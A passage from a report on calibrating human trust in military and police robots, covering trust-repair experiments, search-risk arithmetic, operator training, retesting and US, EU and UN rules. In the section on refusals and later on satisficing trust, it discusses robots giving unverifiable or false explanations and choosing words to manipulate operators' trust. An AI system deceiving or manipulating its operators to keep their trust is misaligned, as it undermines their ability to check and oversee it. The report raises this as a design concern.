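| Weak sensor | Concern for the student | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chose speed | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chose speed | Concern for the student | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chose speed | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

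The students reacted similarly to the robot and the human. They had good reason to doubt that a guide cared about them after it put speed before their safety, since it would probably do so again. They had less reason to trust the other guide's ability again, because a sensor too weak to find one explosive will probably miss the next. An army would have to replace that sensor, whereas it could change a robot's priorities in software.

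These experiments recorded what people said about trust and advice. *Red or blue door* measured reliance more directly, in a simulated military search where 75 people could follow or disregard a drone's advice in a series of rooms.

Trust becomes harder to repair when a robot keeps failing. *When Robots Say No* summarises an experiment in which Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises over several failures. None of them restored trust to its original level, though the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover. This is reassuring for an operator, since a robot that fails repeatedly shouldn't be able to regain trust just by what it says.

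A robot that denies a breach of trust can make matters worse. In *I don't believe you* (2019), 82 people played a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise. They were more likely to retaliate when the robot denied a breach that seemed to show a lack of integrity rather than a lack of competence. Other studies that Kox and colleagues cite have conflicting results on whether denial or apology works better after such a breach. A police or military robot should deny an error only when the denial is true, for example when its log shows that it sent an alert and the operator missed it.

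Webb and Hunt report that promises have had inconsistent results. A robot with fixed software can't keep a promise to do better unless someone repairs it. An adaptive robot might keep one, but nobody would know until it had retrained and passed a test.

Advice on when to apologise also conflicts. Webb and Hunt cite a review in which apologies worked better soon after the error. Kox and colleagues cite a study in which an apology worked only if it came when the person next had to decide whether to trust the robot.

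### A refusal with a good reason

Operators can also lose trust in a robot that has done nothing wrong. *When Robots Say No* used a firefighting game in which 38 people each searched a burning building with a robot and put out fires, some of which required both of them. Halfway through, the robot declined to help because it was guiding someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see. The robot told half the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions it came back after 30 seconds.

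Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game. Without the explanation, the average fell from 8.1 to 4.3 and recovered to 6.2 by the end. With it, the average fell from 8.0 to 4.7 and recovered to 7.9. The explanation barely reduced the initial drop, but it helped players regain trust afterwards.

The robot had been right to leave, so the recovery in trust probably also improved calibration. But the players couldn't check the explanation, and a false one might have restored trust just as well. *When Robots Say No* also mentions a navigation study in which blaming outside circumstances was the most effective explanation. A designer who cared only about trust could program a robot to always blame circumstances such as smoke, whether or not they were the cause.

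A longer questionnaire, completed before and after the game, gave a less favourable result. On a 100-point scale, trust fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are almost the same size. The evidence that the explanation helped therefore comes mainly from the single question players answered during the game.

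### When trust should stay low

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a robot dog that had failed to deliver building materials showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Its 30 student partners then regained 44 per cent of the trust they had lost, and 38 per cent after a failed counting task. The robot's performance had not improved in the meantime. Ratings of its friendliness and communication recovered more than ratings of its competence. Every student saw the apology, so some of the recovery may have happened without it.

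An apology improves calibration only if it brings trust closer to the level the robot's performance justifies. If an operator's trust falls from 0.80 to 0.65 after an error, an apology that restores 44 per cent of the loss raises trust to 0.72.

| Robot's true success rate | Before the apology | After the apology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | Trust is 20 points too low | Trust is 13 points too low |
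| 60% | Trust is 5 points too high | Trust is 12 points too high |

A robot's apology helps its operator if the robot is good but harms them if it is bad. A bad robot would also apologise more often, because it fails more often. A better message would report whether anyone has fixed the fault and, if not, where the robot is likely to fail again.

Trust dampening is meant to lower trust that has grown too high. Webb and Hunt suggest timely warnings when a task may be too difficult for the robot. But such warnings can also protect trust. Kox and colleagues cite a study in which people judged a robot's mishap less harshly if they had heard beforehand that the task was hard for it. A manufacturer could therefore use warnings to get its robot's failures forgiven. Anyone testing a warning should check whether operators inspect more of the robot's work afterwards, because trust ratings alone won't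 show this.

### Expressive robots that make mistakes

A 2026 study in *Science Robotics* examined what happens when a sociable robot starts to fail. Fifty men each talked with a humanoid robot called Pepper while a hidden person controlled it, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. Pepper used the same script with everyone, but it made eye contact, gestured, nodded and made sounds such as "uh-huh" with half of the men and stayed still with the rest.

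The men chose items for surviving on a desert island and ranked paintings, and the robot Pepper argued for different choices. Pepper behaved well in two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons. The researchers recorded activity in the front of the brain with a wearable sensor, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, surveyed the men about their trust and counted how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's.

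After the errors, Pepper's influence on decisions fell by more than half. Errors by the expressive version, but not the still one, also increased activity in brain areas used to reason about other minds. Oxytocin, usually associated with bonding, rose as trust fell. The researchers interpret this rise as a sign of vigilance, but their analysis linking brain activity, oxytocin, trust and behaviour was exploratory.

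The universities' accounts differ on how expressiveness affected trust. Drexel University reports that trust dropped sharply for both versions, but that only the drop for the expressive one affected behaviour. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive version fell faster and further.

Either way, the result contrasts with the experiment in which a robot dog failed to find things but stayed attentive and friendly, and kept its partners' trust. Pepper's errors were themselves rude, and people may forgive poor work from a friendly robot more readily than bad manners. Fragile trust can be useful, since a soldier benefits from quickly losing trust in a robot that talks nonsense. The painting experiment can't show whether the men's trust was well calibrated, because choosing a favourite has no right answer and nobody was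 in danger.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt propose keeping trust at a level good enough for the current task, which they call satisficing trust. If an operator trusts a robot too little for a task, the team can raise that trust or give a person more control so that the task requires less trust. If the robot is becoming poorly suited to the task, the team can lower the operator's trust.

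Reducing the need for trust depends on variable autonomy, in which control passes between person and robot under conditions set in advance. Webb and Hunt would allow a slow rover to map an empty building by itself, but would require more human control over an unreliable drone near civilians. They would also leave moral decisions to people. If a robot watching a building finds a civilian who needs help getting out, it should ask a person which task comes first.

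The system would repeatedly estimate trust from people's behaviour, compare it with what the task requires, and then suggest or take an action. A robot would keep one model of how much it should trust each teammate and another of how much each teammate trusts it. Signs of falling trust in the robot would include more manual overrides, closer monitoring and fewer delegated tasks. After the mission, the team would use simulations based on its records to test whether other actions would have worked better.

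A robot that apologises when it detects falling trust is choosing its words for their effect on the operator, like the planners that manipulated trust. The safest version would let the robot choose when to report its limits but require it to report them accurately.

### Searching a building

Suppose a police team is searching an office building for a gunman. A ground robot scans each room before officers go in. It never reports a person in an empty room, but it sometimes misses someone. If *p* is the chance that the gunman is in a room and *s* is the share of people the robot detects, the risk that remains after an all-clear is

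*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

The commander lets officers enter based on the robot's report if this risk is below 1 per cent. Otherwise, the officers must take control of the robot's camera and approach as if the room were occupied.

| Floor | Chance of the gunman in a room | Robot detects | Officers believe it detects | Risk after an all-clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: lit offices | 10% | 95% | 80% | 0.6% |
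| Second: smoke | 10% | 70% | 95% | 3.2% |
| Third: lit offices, gunman seen nearby | 40% | 95% | 95% | 3.2% |

On the first floor, the officers trust the robot too little because it missed someone last month, before it was repaired. They would put the remaining risk at 2.2 per cent and search every room the slow way. Showing them the robot's test results since the repair would raise their trust to the right level and save time.

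On the second floor, the officers trust the detector too much. They need a specific warning that it misses three people in ten in smoke, and someone should take over the camera. A system that monitored only for falling trust would do nothing, although the officers are in danger. Webb and Hunt expect awareness of the surroundings to be decisive for this kind of warning. In this case, the system would have to detect the smoke and account for its effect on the detector.

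On the third floor, the robot works well and the officers judge it correctly. But a witness has narrowed the search to two rooms, so the robot would now have to detect about 98.5 per cent of people to meet the commander's limit, compared with 91 per cent on the floors below. The officers' trust in the robot should stay the same, but they should take more control because the task has become more dangerous.

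Taking control has its own risks. An operator who has been watching passively may need time to understand the scene and may be out of practice, and can't take over if the radio link fails. People can also lose track of who is in control, as the officer did in Hawley's account of the F/A-18's loss. A robot that changes modes during a search would need to make its current mode obvious to everyone who depends on it.

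### Sensing trust under stress

Webb and Hunt's proposal is an outline, and nobody has tested the whole system on a mission. Okamura and Yamada's experiment supports one part of it by showing that a program can infer over-reliance from people's choices and change their behaviour. But the experiment used a calm online task, where people made a clear choice two or three times a minute. An officer in a smoky corridor may make fewer clear choices, and many of them depend more on cover, orders or time than on trust.

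Body sensors are no easier to interpret, because they also react to danger. The wearable brain sensor worked with men who sat across from Pepper in a laboratory, which is weak evidence that it would work on someone running upstairs in armour. Webb and Hunt themselves say that these measures need more research.

Even a fairly good program for detecting over-trust could give mostly false warnings. Suppose officers over-trust a robot 10 per cent of the time, and the program detects 80 per cent of these cases but also gives a false warning in 20 per cent of the others. In 1,000 checks it would give 80 correct warnings and 180 false ones, so only 31 per cent of its warnings would be right. Officers would soon learn to ignore the warnings, or would waste time checking a robot that they had judged correctly.

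Researchers could test this in a realistic exercise by planting robot errors without telling the officers. Some teams would use the trust sensor, and others would receive only warnings about smoke, darkness and other conditions where the robot performs badly. If both groups caught the same number of errors, there would be little reason to measure trust during a mission.

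## Training, testing and rules for operators

Exercises with planted errors can train operators as well as test them. An officer who watches a robot miss someone in a practice building learns about that fault before using the robot to search for a gunman. But if the robot then learns or receives an update, some of the training is out of date, and most rules for operators give little guidance on when to repeat it.

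### Practice with a robot that fails

Ordinary familiarisation teaches people to work the controls and shows them the robot doing its job. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the effect of also showing people a machine's failures. Twenty-four people ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced a few of the aid's failures in training later checked its advice significantly more thoroughly than those who had not. People who checked poorly were also more likely to follow wrong advice. The experiment was small and involved no robot, but it measured what people checked rather than how much they said they trusted the aid.

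Teaching people about automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, seems to work only partly. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported in 2000, such training reduced how often people followed a wrong instruction, but not how often they missed a problem the automation had failed to report. With a search robot, the second error would mean missing a gunman the robot had not reported, so this training may do least to prevent the most dangerous mistake.

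Crews can learn a robot's common faults from unplanned failures in training, but trainers have to stage the rare ones. If a detector misses three people in ten in smoke, a crew that runs ten searches for someone hidden in smoke has a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss. If it misses one person in 100 in clear air, ten searches give only a 10 per cent chance. Trainers should also tell the crew how rare the staged failures are, because a crew that sees three in an afternoon may decide not to use a good robot.

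Crews also need to practise taking over without warning. A vehicle moving at 5 metres a second covers 40 metres while its operator spends eight seconds working out what is in front of it. An operator who knows that the handover comes at the end of the exercise will react faster than they would on a mission.

RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, compares pairing soldiers with AI to building a cohesive small unit. In the best units, soldiers can recognise one another in the dark by outline and gait. RAND expects the Army to draw on civilian experience but warns that this experience will need a lot of adapting. Hendrickson's *Overcoming the Barriers to Human-Machine Teams* (2019) similarly recommends training people together with their machines so that they can predict what the machines will do.

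Trainers can score how well operators predict what a system will do. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives the example of a soldier in a partly uncrewed convoy who needs to know what the system will do when it meets an obstacle. A trainer could stop the exercise just before the obstacle, ask the soldier what the truck will do, and then let it drive on. Soldiers who are often wrong have a poor mental model of the system, whatever level of trust they report. Repeating the test after the system is retrained would show whether their knowledge had gone out of date.

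Hendrickson also advises personnel to keep "a certain level of distrust". This is too imprecise as a general rule, because operators need to distrust particular functions rather than distrust everything a little.

Armies have less research to build this training on than their plans suggest. Konaev and colleagues, who reviewed American defence research for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that few programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust in human-machine teams directly. Most tried to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and reliability. The reviewers consider those features necessary but not sufficient, and call for more experiments under operational conditions. Their review is almost six years old, and DARPA's triage programme has since studied trust directly, but most experiments on how people respond to wrong advice still take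 place at a screen.

The review also raises a problem for joint operations. It cites a global survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of respondents in China trusted AI, against 25 per cent in the United States. If soldiers from allied countries differ as much, two crews in one coalition could get the same robot and briefing but check the robot quite differently. However, general attitudes only weakly predict trust in a particular machine, so commanders should use a joint exercise to measure whether crews differ before assuming that they do.

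### Testing the robot again, and testing it with people

A certificate covers one version of a robot under the conditions in which it was tested. Retraining can change the robot, and moving it to a new town can change the conditions, but people's trust is slow to adjust to either change.

Proving that a retrained robot is good enough can take longer than retraining it. Suppose an army wants to be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than one person in 100. If the detector makes no errors at all, the number of tests *n* has to satisfy

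0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

which takes 299 tests. If each test in the field takes ten minutes, that is about 50 hours of work, for a system that DARPA can retrain in a day. One miss along the way means many more tests. Simulation is faster, but it can only include the mud and the decoys that somebody thought to simulate.

As an easy first step, testers can run the old and new versions on the same stored sensor data and list every case that only the old version got right, so that crews know where their experience now misleads them. Testers should also compare the new version with the one that originally passed. If each retraining is allowed to reduce the detection rate by one percentage point, ten retrainings can lower it from 95 to 85 per cent.

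None of this shows what the operator will do. Testers need many errors to measure what share operators catch, and a detector that is wrong on one image in 100 takes about 10,000 images to produce 100 errors. Testers can instead plant 100 errors among 1,000 images, which takes a tenth of the time. If the operators catch 80, their true catch rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. The rate will tend to be lower on a real mission, because people look harder when one image in ten has an error than when one in 100 does.

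### Staged release, logging and rollback

An army can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. At first, the new version can run in the background while the old one stays in control and testers compare their outputs. This works well for a detector but less well for driving, because the vehicle never carries out the new version's steering and testers cannot see the results. Next, a few crews who know about the change use the new version, and the rest of the unit follows if nothing goes wrong.

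A small trial will reveal common faults but miss most rare ones. If two vehicles each run 25 missions, they have about a 40 per cent chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 100 missions, so logging has to continue after general release. A useful log records the software version, the sensor data, and the robot's recommendation and confidence level. It should also record what the operator opened, how long they looked at it and what they decided. Without a record of the operator's actions, investigators can establish that the robot was wrong but not whether anyone checked its recommendation.

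Rollback means restoring the earlier version, so somebody has to keep a copy and know which version the crews were used to. After three weeks with the new version, crews may have stopped checking something that the old one gets wrong, so they need to hear about both the update and the rollback. If the army retrained the robot because an enemy had learned to fool it, rollback also restores that weakness.

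### The American directive

The main American text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It was still current in early June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that on 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The 90-day deadline fell in early September, so a newer version may have replaced the provisions described here.

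The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military services must certify that operators have had suitable training. They must also review that training periodically, so that people understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The controls have to show clearly which actions the person performs and which the system performs. Such controls could have helped an officer who forgot that his batteries were in automatic mode.

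The 2023 text covers change fairly thoroughly. Before a system that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that somebody will watch for changes in its surroundings, data and use. Any change made after the first round of operational testing needs appropriate tests to make sure critical safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that its earlier approval no longer covers it. The word "substantially" matters a great deal for a robot that retrains often, because a long series of small changes may never trigger the review.

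The exclusions matter as much as the requirements:

- The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms. A drone that wrongly reports an empty house can get a soldier killed, but it falls outside the text.
- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, need no senior review. The robots at Fort Knox, where a person decided to fire, would probably belong here.
- Nor do supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects such as missiles. That describes much of Patriot's work, and Patriot has the best-documented record of over-trust.
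- The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Armed systems in the second and third groups must still meet the testing and training requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The directive deals with over-trust better than that verdict suggests, because its definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between person and machine. An operator's approval of a bad target after only a glance can therefore count as a failure that designers should have made less likely.

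The Pentagon's practice seems to lag behind its written policy. The US Government Accountability Office questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, and four said its requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

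Newer orders mainly emphasize speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This is sensible for equipment that stays the same, but when a system learns, someone has to test it to find out whether the change is material. Under the memorandum, however, a delivery does not count as a success until operators have the training to use the system safely.

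Responsibility for testing is also changing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a single task force for the operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. Combining these jobs makes it easier to test robots with the people who will use them, and gives the people who must field the robots a say in whether the robots pass.

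A Senate committee has proposed stronger safeguards in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. These include, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a way for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central record of failures and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially valuable because they include errors that operators caught, which accident reports leave out. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, and the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

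### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

British policy is broader. JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including unarmed systems. It puts into practice five principles from 2022. One requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers provide for this explicitly. Each project must largely decide what "appropriately" means. A unit could define it with a pass mark, such as operators correctly predicting what the robot will do in nine situations out of ten.

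The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, and override or stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement where it would be disproportionate.

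The training experiment from 2000 suggests that people can be aware of a bias without resisting it. The Act would be stricter on police if it required evidence that overseers catch errors.

The Act also covers systems that learn. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not, so a provider could get a range of future behaviour approved in advance. This is workable if the range is narrow and someone tests the system's behaviour at its limits.

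Police forces have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in law enforcement. An amendment postponed the duties from 2 August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already in use by the new date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act gave older systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A police drone that only looks for hidden people may not count as high-risk, since the law-enforcement list focuses on uses such as profiling and weighing evidence. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

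No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 gave government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block a result.

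The Red Cross wants the instrument to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The first prohibition would directly affect weapons that learn, because one that keeps learning in the field is hard to call predictable. A weapon that learns between missions and then passes a new test might qualify as predictable. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons with or without the instrument, but neither that law nor the Geneva talks cover ordinary policing.

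### Police policies

In July 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. They placed an explosive on the robot's arm and detonated it near him. Six years later, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that would have let police use robots in a similar way, but reversed the decision within about a week, after protests. North Dakota had taken a different course in 2015 with a law on police drones.

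| | San Francisco's draft policy on robots (2022) | North Dakota's law on drones (2015) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethal weapons | Allowed as a last resort when lives are in imminent danger | Forbidden |
| Who authorises | One of a few named senior commanders | A judge, for surveillance in criminal investigations, with exceptions such as emergencies |
| Who verifies | The commander judges that other options have failed or won't work | A supervisor confirms that the flight record is accurate |
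| What police record | Uses of the equipment, in a yearly public report that state law requires | The length, path and purpose of each surveillance flight |

Both texts are about permission to use a robot. That focus suits a robot that an officer steers, because the officer sees the camera feed and the robot gives no advice, but not a drone that reads number plates or reports that a garden is empty. The drone's detector can be wrong even if a judge has properly authorised the flight, and a perfect record of the flight path won't reveal the error.

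Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, who was arrested after a false facial-recognition match, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a match alone. They also need independent evidence before putting the matched person in a photo line-up. Police could apply the same rule to drones by requiring an officer to read a car's number plate and confirm why the car is wanted before stopping it.

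### Is a human decision enough?

Officials often respond to worries about autonomous weapons by saying that a person makes the decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

There is a good case for insisting on this. A person may know that a friendly patrol is in the village, or that the man with the long object is a farmer, when the robot does not. A person can also refuse an unlawful order and answer for a decision in court. People catch errors too, as in Baltimore County, where the three reviewers took about two minutes to see that there was no gun.

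Human approval protects people only if the person approving would sometimes refuse. In the drone-strike experiments, participants reversed about two thirds of their decisions on whether to fire when a robot disagreed at random, although they could have refused every time. Under the American directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target, and the definition sets no minimum for how long the operator must look or what they must be able to see.

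Requiring approval also protects more than allowing a veto, because a weapon that needs approval won't fire if the operator is distracted, while one that waits only for an objection will. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. People who only monitor will find that warning harder to follow.

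The usual remedy for false approvals is a second reviewer. Suppose a detector flags 100 targets, of which 90 are real and 10 are false, and a careful reviewer approves 90 per cent of the real ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. A second reviewer who judges equally well and independently cuts the false approvals from three to about one. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the targets might approve 98 per cent of the remaining real ones and 80 per cent of the false ones, which would leave between two and three false approvals on average.

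| Who reviews | Real targets approved | False targets approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who approves everything | 90 | 10 |
| One careful reviewer | 81 | 3 |
| Two independent reviewers | 73 | 0.9 |
| A second reviewer who defers to the first | 79 | 2.4 |

The percentages are invented, but there is evidence that the last row is more realistic. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong automated instructions, and missed unreported problems, as often as people working alone. Real independence also has a drawback, because two strict reviewers reject 17 real targets, some of which may be about to shoot.

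Another remedy for over-reliance is to set a minimum time for each decision. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice on food, including a delay before the advice appeared. As a group, these methods led to less over-reliance than showing the advice with an explanation. People least liked the designs that worked best, so operators would probably press to have them removed.

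Minimum times also limit how many robots one person can supervise. If an operator must spend at least 30 seconds on each alert and each drone sends one every two minutes, the operator can supervise at most four drones. An army that buys robots so that it needs fewer soldiers will find that limit hard to accept.

Independent information is probably the most useful of the three remedies, because ten people looking at a cropped image like the one at Fort Knox could all make the same mistake. A wide view, an image from another type of sensor or a current map of friendly units would give even one reviewer a chance to notice it. Mayer describes trust in military AI as building up in layers, from sensor data to autonomous vehicles to advice for commanders. A commander who sees only the final advice has very little to check it against, so commanders need independent information too.

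False targets planted in exercises would show whether the safeguard works. Testers should also count the real targets that operators reject, or operators will learn to pass the test by refusing everything. Operators also need to know that nobody will punish them for an honest refusal that turns out to be wrong.

A crew facing a ballistic missile has no time for any of this. The human decision that matters comes earlier, when a commander chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode, against which kinds of target and for how long. There is usually time for a second person to check that decision, using the latest test results and information about the day's friendly flights.
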